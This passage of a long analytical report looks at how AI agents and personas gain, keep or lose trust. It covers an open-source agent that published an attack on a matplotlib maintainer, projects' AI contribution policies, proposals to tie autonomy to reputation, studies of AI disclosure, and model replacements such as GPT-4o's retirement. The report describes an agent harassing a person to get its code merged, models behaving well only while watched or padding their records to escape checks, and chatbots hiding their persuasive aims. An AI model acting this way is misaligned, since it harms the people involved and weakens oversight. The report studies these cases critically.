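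The attack won the agent some sympathy but no access. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. But those commenters could not merge code into matplotlib, and the maintainers who could did not change their minds. Similar pressure might work better on someone who runs a project alone. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that maintainers of smaller projects, who have less help, already fear a flood of submissions from agents.

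The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in a follow-up on his blog, The Shamblog. It describes very light supervision through messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

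GitHub's activity log is the best evidence of autonomy. The agent worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. This is stronger evidence against constant human control than against a single instruction. In Actuarial Review's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, Shambaugh accepts that someone could have steered the agent part of the time.

The agent apologised within days but kept submitting changes to other projects. The operator left it running for six days after the attack, and the account went inactive only after the operator came forward. The operator also apologised to Shambaugh, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*.

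The technology magazine Ars Technica published quotes fabricated by AI in a story about the dispute. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* reports that the magazine withdrew the story. Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that Ars Technica had a reputation to protect, its readers knew whom to blame, and a reporter took responsibility. He argues that the same pressure cannot discipline an untraceable agent whose operator can edit or copy it at will.

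### How software projects have responded

Most of the written rules on AI contributions date from 2026. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found 118 policies in 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) extended the search to 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations, and found 281.

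| Share of policies that | First survey (118 policies) | Second survey (281 policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow AI help | 78% | 83.3% (for code) |
| Discourage or forbid it | 22% (discourage) | 14.9% (forbid, for code) |
| Require contributors to disclose it | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3% (a high level) |

The apparent move towards permission may come from the change in categories between the two surveys. A policy that mildly discouraged AI would have been counted as opposing AI in the first survey but perhaps not in the second. The researchers also found a policy in only 245 (12%) of the 2,000 repositories in the second survey.

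Permission to use AI is also very different from permission for an agent to contribute by itself. Hora and colleagues found 189 policies that require a high level of human involvement and only three that accept full automation. They also counted 26 explicit bans on autonomous agents, several of which name OpenClaw. A good record doesn't exempt an agent from such a ban.

Some projects don't allow AI on the tasks newcomers usually start with. The *Policy on generative AI* for silx, a set of scientific tools, bars contributors from using AI on tasks marked as easy, because those tasks are meant for people to learn from. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* has a similar rule for "good first issues". An agent would have to start with harder work, where maintainers have more reason to want an established contributor.

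When an agent does good work, the credit often goes to a person. About 43% of the policies in the second survey make the human contributor responsible for the result. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell people to remove any label that lists an AI as co-author and to take ownership of every line. The Linux kernel's maintainers recently stopped requiring contributors to name the model they used, to avoid "free advertising" for AI companies. They evidently think a credit in the history of Linux would be worth something to those companies.

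People with a good record are better placed to use AI. The maintainers of Mypy, a tool for checking Python code, close pull requests from new contributors if AI wrote most of the code with little human input. PocketBase temporarily restricted pull requests to existing collaborators after a large number of AI submissions. Rules like these make an existing reputation more valuable, because newcomers have fewer chances to earn one.

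Maintainers mostly deal with poor AI work by closing requests (91 of the 188 countermeasures in the second survey) and banning accounts (39). The Ghostty project also keeps a public list of people who submit bad AI-generated work, which other projects can consult, so a bad record can spread between projects. Kai Gritun's case suggests that a good record, by contrast, may get an agent little more than a reply.

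These rules are still changing. In February 2026 a contributor to NuttX, an operating system for small devices, called a vote on adopting matplotlib's policy. Another participant suggested wording that would punish low-value submissions but allow good ones from agents (NuttX mailing list, 2026). The maintainers of NetBox, a tool for managing computer networks, removed a ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote guidance for coding agents instead. Even OpenClaw's maintainers are reconsidering how they decide which contributors to trust, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral*. Shambaugh told MJ Rathbun that matplotlib's policy would change as AI becomes more capable and reliable.

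### Autonomy in return for reputation

Tomašev and colleagues propose a much more direct link between an agent's record and its freedom. Each person or agent delegating a task would decide how good a record it requires. Under this system, which they call graduated authority, an agent with little trust would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention.

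One argument for giving agents with good records more access and authority is that human attention is scarce. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests eventually approve them without looking properly. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions a day and a reviewer can check 100. Proven agents take 800 and make errors in 0.1% of them, while new agents take the other 200 and make errors in 5%. Checking at random would catch about one of the day's roughly 11 errors, while checking only new agents would catch about five. Reputation would also give agents and their operators a reason to behave well, because a damaged record would reduce future earnings.

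The proposal limits what an agent can gain from a good record. An agent whose reputation is above some threshold could get standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only for the task at hand, with human approval where appropriate. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would cancel its permissions at once.

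Authority over other agents would also have limits. An agent that delegated part of a task could hand over only the permissions needed for that part. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may be good at a job and still bad at judging who else can do it, so it might need an outside verifier to approve its choice. A coding agent with hundreds of merged changes might not be fit to decide which other agents' changes to merge.

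### Whether a good record should reduce supervision

The main objection to graduated authority is that a good reputation would directly reduce supervision. An agent or operator with harmful aims would have a reason to behave well until checks became rare. Good behaviour under observation would then be weaker evidence of what the agent would do later. Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour.

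Reduced supervision can also keep an agent's reputation artificially high. If nobody checks the agent's work, fewer of its failures enter the record, and its good score becomes a reason to continue leaving the work unchecked. Complaints or obvious damage would reveal some failures, but subtle ones might go unnoticed.

Another difficulty is the number of tasks needed as evidence. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a serious failure, an observer can be reasonably confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks with no serious failure. An agent can complete thousands of small tasks much faster than a person, but they have to resemble the work it will do next. Correcting thousands of spelling mistakes, for example, is little evidence that an agent can safely control payments. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could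 inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs.

An agent's record may also come from a different model than the one it now runs on. MJ Rathbun's operator switched it between models from several companies, so its GitHub history mixed the models' work. A reputation system that tracked only the account could give a new model the freedom an earlier one had earned.

The limits on high-stakes access answer part of the objection, because a good record alone would not get an agent into a hospital's systems. But they depend on somebody correctly judging which tasks are high-stakes, and many minor permissions can add up to a dangerous one. A safer version would keep some random checks on every agent, however good its record. In the example above, the reviewer could reserve 20 of the 100 daily checks for proven agents and still catch about four of the new agents' errors instead of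 five. If the proven agents' error rate rose to 5%, those 20 checks would find about one error a day, so the reviewer would probably notice the change within a week. Random checks are much less useful against a single deliberate act, which is a good reason to require approval in advance wherever one act could do serious harm.

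## Does an audience's trust survive learning that the agent is an AI?

Some of the maintainers who merged Kai Gritun's code may not have known that an AI had written it. How much trust an agent loses when people learn that it is an AI probably depends on when they learn it. Lobstar Wilde's followers knew from the start, so they had nothing to discover. People who see a label on a chat or an advertisement find out before they have come to trust the agent, and fewer of them may ever do so. Late discovery should be the most damaging, because followers may already have given money or affection to somebody who doesn't exist, and they may also punish the deceit.

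### People who admit to using AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested whether people lose trust when they disclose that they used AI. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, disclosure consistently lowered trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People who often used AI themselves reacted the same way.

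The explanation that best fitted the results was that people saw using AI as a less legitimate way to do the work. Schilke and Reimann found that neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust.

These results concern trust in a person, so they only partly apply to an agent that is openly an AI. A student expects the professor's own judgement, and a client is partly paying for the designer's effort, so either may feel that the person took a shortcut by using AI. Nobody expects human effort from an AI agent. People may doubt its competence, but it can reduce that doubt by building a good record. The results apply more directly to an operator who passes off an agent's work as their own.

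Human creators on TikTok face a similar penalty. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) found that labelling content as AI-generated reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less of a bond with the creator and thought the creator had made less effort. But *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some disclosures of AI use in news writing lowered readers' trust.

### Why persuasion can survive a loss of trust

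Labelling a message as AI-written can leave its persuasive effect almost unchanged. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who the author was.

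Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed the increase by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed the label.

Trust can fall without persuasion falling much, because readers may accept a claim for the reasons given as well as on its author's word, and lower trust weakens only the author's word. Suppose nine points of a ten-point shift in readers' views come from the reasons and one from the author's word. Halving trust in the author would then reduce the shift by half a point, too little for this experiment to detect. The messages also cited evidence and endorsements from experts, so readers could rely on the experts' credibility instead of the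 AI's.

Another reason is that people risk nothing by changing a survey answer. A reader could accept an AI's argument about college sport and still refuse to let the AI do their taxes.

Studies can also disagree because they measure different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when told that an AI had written them. People can give an argument a low rating and still change their minds because of it. In another experiment in the survey, people rated the source of some advice as less competent when they learned that an AI had written it, but they were just as willing to use the advice.

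Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw a prominent label based on the EU's design. Another saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would take and an order to conceal its aim.

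| What people were told | Average change of opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| The chatbot was an AI | 13.1 |
| The chatbot was an AI, and what its instructions were | 6.3 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label alone failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, recognised this. But this can't be the whole explanation. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, only 31% of the readers who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, and the label still made no difference.

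Revealing the instructions roughly halved the effect. It also made people argue back more, rate the chatbot as colder and support stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Disclosure might have less impact as people get used to such notices. But participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, so it might have more impact in ordinary life, where people can leave at once.

A brief notice may not be enough to reveal an AI's purpose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found, in two studies with 2,012 participants, that chatbots could steer shoppers towards sponsored products largely without their noticing. Labels like those in online shops did not seem to be enough to make shoppers notice the persuasion.

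### Virtual influencers

Virtual influencers are computer-generated characters that promote products on social media. People usually run them, so few are AI agents, but they provide the closest evidence on how disclosure affects a persona's income.

*Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) reports two online experiments with 674 young American women who used Instagram. A prominent notice that an influencer was virtual made the influencer less credible than a subtle notice did. Lower credibility was associated with a worse opinion of the brand and less intention to buy.

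*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* also found, in a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, that disclosing that a virtual influencer was AI reduced clicks on links and the number of people who watched three seconds of a video. The drop was largest for highly realistic characters, apparently because the disclosure contradicted viewers' expectations. Among people already familiar with virtual influencers, however, realistic characters that disclosed being AI drew more engagement than less humanlike ones.

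Disclosing a motive also affects trust. *Novelty vs. trust in virtual influencers* found that humanlike characters earned more trust than anime-like ones and made people more willing to buy, but only when the post did not disclose a sponsor.

*Personality Over Looks* (Kaiser, Manewitsch and colleagues, 2024) measured purchases rather than intentions or clicks, by sending 2,000 Americans through a mock social network and an online shop. According to *Designing Influence*, participants bought more of the recommended products than chance would predict. This is weak evidence that the recommendations worked, because any product shown prominently might sell better than chance. The study did not test how disclosure affects purchases, so that effect remains unknown.

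### What happened to personas exposed late

People who use AI are trusted less if someone else exposes it than if they disclose it themselves, according to an article on Schilke and Reimann's research from the University of Arizona. But the publicity from exposure can also enlarge an audience.

The Velvet Sundown, a supposed rock band, released its first albums on Spotify in June 2025. It had about 300,000 monthly listeners as suspicion spread that it was AI-generated, and more than 550,000 soon afterwards (BGR, *An AI-Generated Rock Band Topped 500,000 Listeners On Spotify*). By the time it admitted in July that it was AI-generated, it had more than a million (ABS-CBN, *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band admits*, 2025). After the admission it had more than 1.4 million, according to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*. By 18 September it had fallen to about 400,000, according to a 2025 blog at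 the Technical University of Madrid (UPM).

Exposure therefore seems to have helped at first, probably because the news made people curious. The later fall of about 70% could reflect lost trust, but curiosity fades anyway, and Spotify may have recommended the songs less. Attitudes to AI music were also worsening. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) cites surveys in which net interest fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. Even so, the band had more listeners in September than when the suspicion began. These numbers show that an audience can survive exposure, but they don't show whether trust can, because playing a song involves almost no risk.

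The creator of Emily Hart, the invented Trump supporter, uses the pseudonym Sam. He told KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* that she gained about 15,000 followers within weeks. Her subscription page brought in a few thousand dollars within days. Sam says many paying subscribers did not care when he told them she was AI-generated. Two or three wrote that they had guessed but would support her because she supported Trump. Sam has a reason to play down the deception, but the replies are plausible if subscribers were paying for agreement and company.

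Instagram banned Emily Hart's account in February 2026, two months before the press revealed who ran it (IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI*), so nobody can tell how many followers would have left by choice after the exposure. Sam's attempt at a left-wing persona failed much sooner. Viewers recognised the character as AI, called the posts "slop" and ignored them, although it was also less developed than Emily.

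Exposing an account does not reliably get it banned. Jessica Foster's account came down after reporters exposed it, according to DT Next's *MAGA fans swooned over this blonde 'dream girl'*. But when a journalist at Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, sent Meta ten similar accounts, nine were still online when the article appeared.

### Audiences that want an AI

Some audiences value a persona because it is artificial, and such a persona can lose its standing if they learn that a human does more of the work than they thought. GOAT's price fell, for example, when a misspelling made Truth Terminal's followers suspect a human author.

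Novelty is part of the attraction, but the AI Village's second fundraiser suggested that it wears off. Openly artificial characters also don't create false expectations. MediaCat's *Influencer study* describes an experiment by Venciute, Yue and colleagues in which cartoon-like virtual influencers did about as well as human ones on engagement and intention to buy, and better than realistic virtual ones. The researchers concluded that consumers prefer either a real person or "unambiguous artificiality". A realistic virtual persona may seem like neither.

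People can bond with a character they know is artificial. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* reports that people respond socially to AI influencers even when they know what they are. Any Malu, a Brazilian cartoon character, has almost four million YouTube subscribers, though no one mistakes her for a real woman.

### What the law requires

The main disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. People and firms that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text on matters of public interest, must also disclose that they used it, as the law firm Cobalt explains. They don't have to disclose this for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

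Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not these duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output in a form that software can detect.

The Act is harder to apply to invented personas. It defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A picture of Jessica Foster beside Donald Trump fits this, but a portrait of her alone may not. Article 50 also has no rule for a person who secretly writes an AI's posts, which was the deception that Truth Terminal's followers feared.

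In the United States, disclosure rules vary by state. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure protects the operator. New York passed a law in December 2025, due to take effect in June 2026, that requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. Both laws apply mainly when an operator uses an audience to make money or influence votes, so an undisclosed persona could gather followers for months before either law applied to it.

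### Whether disclosure limits accumulation

One view is that disclosing that an agent is an AI removes only the influence that rests on deception. An agent that persuades with good arguments, or attracts people because it is an AI, should lose little. A persona whose followers believe they have befriended a nurse in New York could lose a great deal. This view also implies that if an AI label loses the agent a click, that click depended on the viewer not knowing an AI was involved.

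But Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust even when people already knew about the use of AI. If the same is true of agents, the reminder itself lowers trust, and compulsory labels would somewhat slow honest operators in building trust too. Disclosing an agent's purpose would limit its influence much more. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and learning its instructions still halved its effect. A rule requiring this disclosure would depend on operators describing their instructions truthfully, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making the disclosures open to audit.

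Disclosure may also make an audience more durable. Suppose a hidden persona gains 1,000 followers a week and a disclosed one gains 600. After a year they have 52,000 and 31,200. If exposure then drove away 80% of the hidden persona's followers, 10,400 would remain. Hiding would therefore produce the larger audience on average only if the chance of exposure were below 50%. These rates are assumptions, and the case for disclosure is strongest for an operator who wants to keep the audience. An operator who expects to collect the money within days, as Sam did, has much less reason to disclose.

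## Do followers stay when the model behind a persona changes?

Followers who know that a persona is artificial may still not know which model produces its words. Pash could have moved Lobstar Wilde to another company's model without telling anyone, and developers regularly replace the models behind products that millions of people use. Whether followers stay probably depends on what they valued, which could be the agent's manner, their history with it or the convenience of a familiar name.

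Followers can also stay without trusting the agent. They may keep using it out of habit, or feel attached to it, but not rely on it when that could go badly. Researchers have mostly measured use and attachment, so there is less evidence about trust. Most of the evidence comes from people who talk privately to a chatbot, who have a closer tie to it than followers usually have to a public account.

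### New weights under the same product name

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, kept the ChatGPT name, and removed the old model from most users' menus. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives a dated history of these events and notes that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during GPT-5's launch demonstration.

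Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many complained GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had built with GPT-4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. In October it promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to the one people had liked.

Users who chose GPT-4o after that did not always get it. By late September, according to Wu, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. The GPT-4o that users wanted back had also behaved differently from month to month under the same name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it flatter people too much.

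OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. The company said it had since improved the personality of newer models and given users more control over their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

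*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of them expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business that used the model as a partner. About a third of the posts did one or both. One user who had named a companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

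Part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with the strongest language about coercion, but that sample is too small to give a reliable figure. Some of these users might have accepted GPT-5 more readily if they could have tried it and switched back.

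Wu studied the campaign for much longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of these posts, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. The shares of those that mentioned each reason are below, and a post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts |
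|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11% |

Users mentioned the model's style almost three times as often as their history of working with it. This ratio may exaggerate the difference, because 63% of the posts about personalised help and shared history also mentioned the relationship, and a relationship is partly made of shared history. Still, users could keep their old conversations after the switch but not the old style, so it makes sense that they complained about style more often.

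Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small study of online reactions in English and Chinese, reports that many users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable while others grieved. Users complained about the new model's abilities as well as its lack of warmth. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English comments, quotes one person who cried all morning over a lost friend and another who found that the new model struggled with reasoning. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who called GPT-5 a disaster but felt better after finding the older models in the settings.

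Users may also have been wrong about what they had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors were less empathetic and found that empathy had not changed. The newer models may still have differed in humour, phrasing or willingness to play along, and users may have described any unfamiliar manner as cold.

### Why neither figure measures trust

Lai's percentages describe posts by people who were already protesting. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so 27% of posts may not mean 27% of protesters. People who liked GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. People who moved to a rival chatbot without posting under the hashtag would also be missing from the sample, which may be one reason Lai found few reports of people switching.

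OpenAI's 0.1% has almost the opposite problem, because it seems to be a share of all users, and the company had restored GPT-4o only for those who paid. If 5% of users paid, the figure would be 2% of those who could choose the model. It also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once a week and people who had already cancelled their accounts.

A small share of users can also be a large number of people. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, as Lopez assumed in the essay on chatbot personas, 0.1% would be 190,000, about 30 times the 6,270 accounts in Wu's data.

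The remaining 99.9% continued to use ChatGPT with another model. This is good evidence that most of the audience stayed with the product, but weak evidence that they trusted the new model as much as the old one. Someone could keep asking ChatGPT for recipes but stop asking it about their marriage or their medication. They might also trust the new model more. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people through a switch and record what they let each model do and how often they checked its work, which none of these studies did.

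*LLM Spirals of Delusion* notes that OpenAI's launch emphasised GPT-5's lower rate of made-up statements. If that improvement carried over to ordinary use, some people were mourning a model that deserved less trust than GPT-5.

### Changed behaviour under the same name

The Replika app gives each user a chatbot companion, which the user names and gets to know over time. On 3 February 2023, its maker removed erotic role play without warning. Users still had the same app and a companion with the same name, but the companion now rejected them. De Freitas and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) builds partly on their research.

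Researchers compared 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit before and after the update. Users went from writing about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day to writing 60 positive and 141 negative ones. The total number of posts also rose sharply, so the negative share grew less than the count did, from about 25% to 38%. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Negativity did not rise similarly during the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

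The researchers also read 100 posts that software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to a change in the user's companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. For these users, the familiar name did not make up for the changed behaviour.

Forum posts over-represent upset users, and other events could have influenced the posts, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update after which the companion either stayed the same or became cold and turned down attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the old companion. All participants then rated how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100.

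| Imagined update | No way back | Old version available |
|---|---|---|
| The companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| The companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

When the companion had become cold, offering the old version back reduced mourning by about 12 points, seemingly because people were less inclined to think the companion had become someone else. Mourning was still far higher than if nothing had changed. When the companion had stayed the same, the offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a change they had not noticed. A developer that offers the old version back after a harmless update may therefore create some of the doubt it wants to prevent.

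Even an improvement can make a companion seem different. In another experiment, with 302 users, some participants imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language. On average, they rated the change in its identity at 46 out of 100, compared with 18 when nothing had changed, but mourning rose only from 14 to 21. Mourning averaged 40 among participants who imagined that their companion could now hold more conversations at once and was in love with more than 600 other users. People can evidently accept a good deal of change if it doesn't damage the relationship.

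These experiments measured feelings about imaginary updates, and nobody had to decide whether to cancel a subscription. But they isolate the effect of the companion's behaviour better than the GPT-4o case does, because participants were told that everything else about the companion was the same.

Ru also cites an analysis by Do and colleagues of how users on several platforms responded to disruptions of their AI companions. According to Ru, major updates and disruptions can come with more negative posts, descriptions of loss and a wish for the earlier version. Some users reacted in much the same way when Replika's maker removed a feature as when OpenAI replaced a model. A likely reason is that users can't see a model's weights and have to judge any change by how the chatbot behaves.

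### Moving a companion to another model

Some users try to move a companion themselves when a developer withdraws the model behind it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. About 17% were mainly about coping with model updates and loss. ChatGPT came up far more often than purpose-built companion apps, so the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 affected many members. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that when GPT-5 came out, discussion of model changes in a companion community rose by 0.85 standard deviations and posts about creativity and sharing fell by 0.69.

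In the members' method, the user asks the companion to describe its own style in detail while the old model is still available, and saves the description along with logs of important conversations. After the switch, the user adds the description to the new model's standing instructions and retells the shared stories. The user corrects the new companion when it sounds wrong and praises it when it sounds right.

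This worked well enough for some people. One wrote that a daily ritual and saved records had kept the couple together through the change to GPT-5. For others it failed. One user grieved because their companions were "nothing like themselves" on GPT-5, and GPT-5 told another user that it was a different being. Someone else applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to GPT-4o.

Nobody can estimate a success rate from these accounts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could collect only top-ranked posts, and emotional stories of both success and loss are likely to get votes. People who lost a companion may also have left the community.

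Users can lose even more when they move a persona to another company's service. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 adults living in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support. One of them had spent months developing a romantic companion on ChatGPT. After OpenAI made changes, he said the company had "lobotomized" her, and he tried to recreate her on another platform. He described the result as "a xerox of a Xerox". He had lost both her original manner and months of shared context, so we can't tell from his case which loss mattered more.

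Whether users try to move a companion may depend on what they believe it is. Lai describes research by Banks on the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. People who thought of their companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on a different service, while people who thought it was bound to the app grieved as if it had died. The user who wrote about Rui seems to have believed that Rui was bound to the app. The users in Lopez's essay who saved files to restart a persona on another company's model clearly thought of it as portable.

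If a developer withdraws the model behind 10,000 private companions, each user has to decide whether to rebuild their own. The operator of a public persona can move it to a new model once for all its followers, which makes the audience easier to keep but also makes the change easier to hide.

### Whether the same files produce the same conduct

An operator who changes an agent's model usually loads the same persona, memory and rules into the new one. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether this preserves the agent's conduct. They describe an agent as

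A = (M, Σ, P)

where M is the model, Σ is the persona and memory that the operator supplies, and P is the task and its format. The test was to replace M while keeping Σ and P the same. A difference counted as drift only if it was larger than the difference between two separate sessions with the same model.

Kang and colleagues gave three open models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same persona: a workplace assistant that treated rules as non-negotiable, with memories of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. In each run, the agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an action in a realistic scenario, and finally answered someone who challenged its choice. Another model judged whether the final choice followed the rules. There were 5,760 runs across all conditions.

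| Model behind the same persona | Runs with a strong promise to comply | Runs that broke the rules after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 100% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 5.5% |
| GLM | 100% | 6.2% |

Moving the agent from Gemma to GLM would roughly double its rate of violations. Moving it between GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference. The persona and memory improved compliance by 5.8 percentage points on Gemma but had no clear effect on the other two models. Telling the agent that its values had survived a recent update did not improve compliance.

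A follower would struggle to notice the change. In every run, the agent promised to follow the rules, so asking it whether it still had the same principles would reveal nothing. A follower who counted violations instead would need to check about 600 decisions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.9% to 6.2%.

The drift was small in absolute terms, and the evidence for it is not strong. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons. The tasks were multiple-choice, and the agent's memories were written for the experiment instead of building up over months of use. No audience took part, so the study did not directly test whether followers would stay.

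Even so, it suggests how followers could keep trusting an agent after they no longer have good reason to. An operator can easily copy a persona's name, jokes and stated values to a cheaper model, but its judgement is harder to copy. Followers who recognise the persona may go on trusting its judgement anyway. By contrast, GPT-5's critics noticed the change at once because the model's manner was unfamiliar, though its answers may have become more accurate.

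### Public personas that change model or performer

Neuro-sama, an AI streamer created by a programmer known as Vedal, has kept a large audience even though Vedal has replaced the language model behind it. Its name, animated character and relationship with Vedal, who often appears on the stream, all continued. Many viewers also expect Vedal to work on the system, so an upgrade can be part of the entertainment.

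This shows that a persona's following can survive a new model. It doesn't show how many followers left or joined because of each change, since a growing channel can lose old viewers while attracting more new ones. Some viewers may also come mainly for Vedal, who has not been replaced.

Kizuna AI is a Japanese virtual YouTuber whose voice and movements, despite the name, came from a human performer. When new performers began to voice the same avatar in 2019, much of the audience objected. The character's name and appearance had stayed the same, so fans evidently valued something else as well.

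The two cases differ in more than their outcomes. Kizuna AI's fans could hear a different voice immediately, and some were loyal to the original voice actor, whose job seemed to be under threat. Neuro-sama can keep the same voice when its language model is replaced, and few viewers are likely to worry about what happens to the old model. A fairer comparison would be a new model that gave Neuro-sama a noticeably different sense of humour.

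Claude Opus 3 has had its own newsletter since Anthropic retired the model. The newsletter gives an old model a new outlet, whereas ChatGPT gave users a new model in the same product. The newsletter's readership could therefore show that a model can keep an audience after leaving the main product, but not whether people would accept different weights under the name Claude Opus 3.

The retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet offers slightly better evidence. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that admirers held for the model in San Francisco in 2025, after Anthropic had shut off access to it. One speaker wondered whether everything about themselves came from listening to the model, and the event ended with an attempt to resurrect it. Anthropic had already released Claude 4, so the attendees could have kept talking to a Claude, but they did not find the newer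 model an adequate replacement. However, people who attend a funeral for a model are not typical users.

### Recognising a character without identifying an individual

These disputes are partly about what the persona is. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, argues that people can recognise a character without knowing which individual, if any, they have met again. Loi starts with a reader who thinks an unfamiliar text sounds just like Claude. The reader doesn't need to know which model wrote it, and the writer could have been a human parodist.

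Loi compares this to music. An experienced listener can recognise the style of David Gilmour, the Pink Floyd guitarist, in a new guitar solo, even if someone else is playing. The style is real because it helps the listener predict what such a player would do in a new piece. An AI's character could likewise be a stable set of tendencies, such as what it notices in a question and how it disagrees, which people learn to recognise across many tasks.

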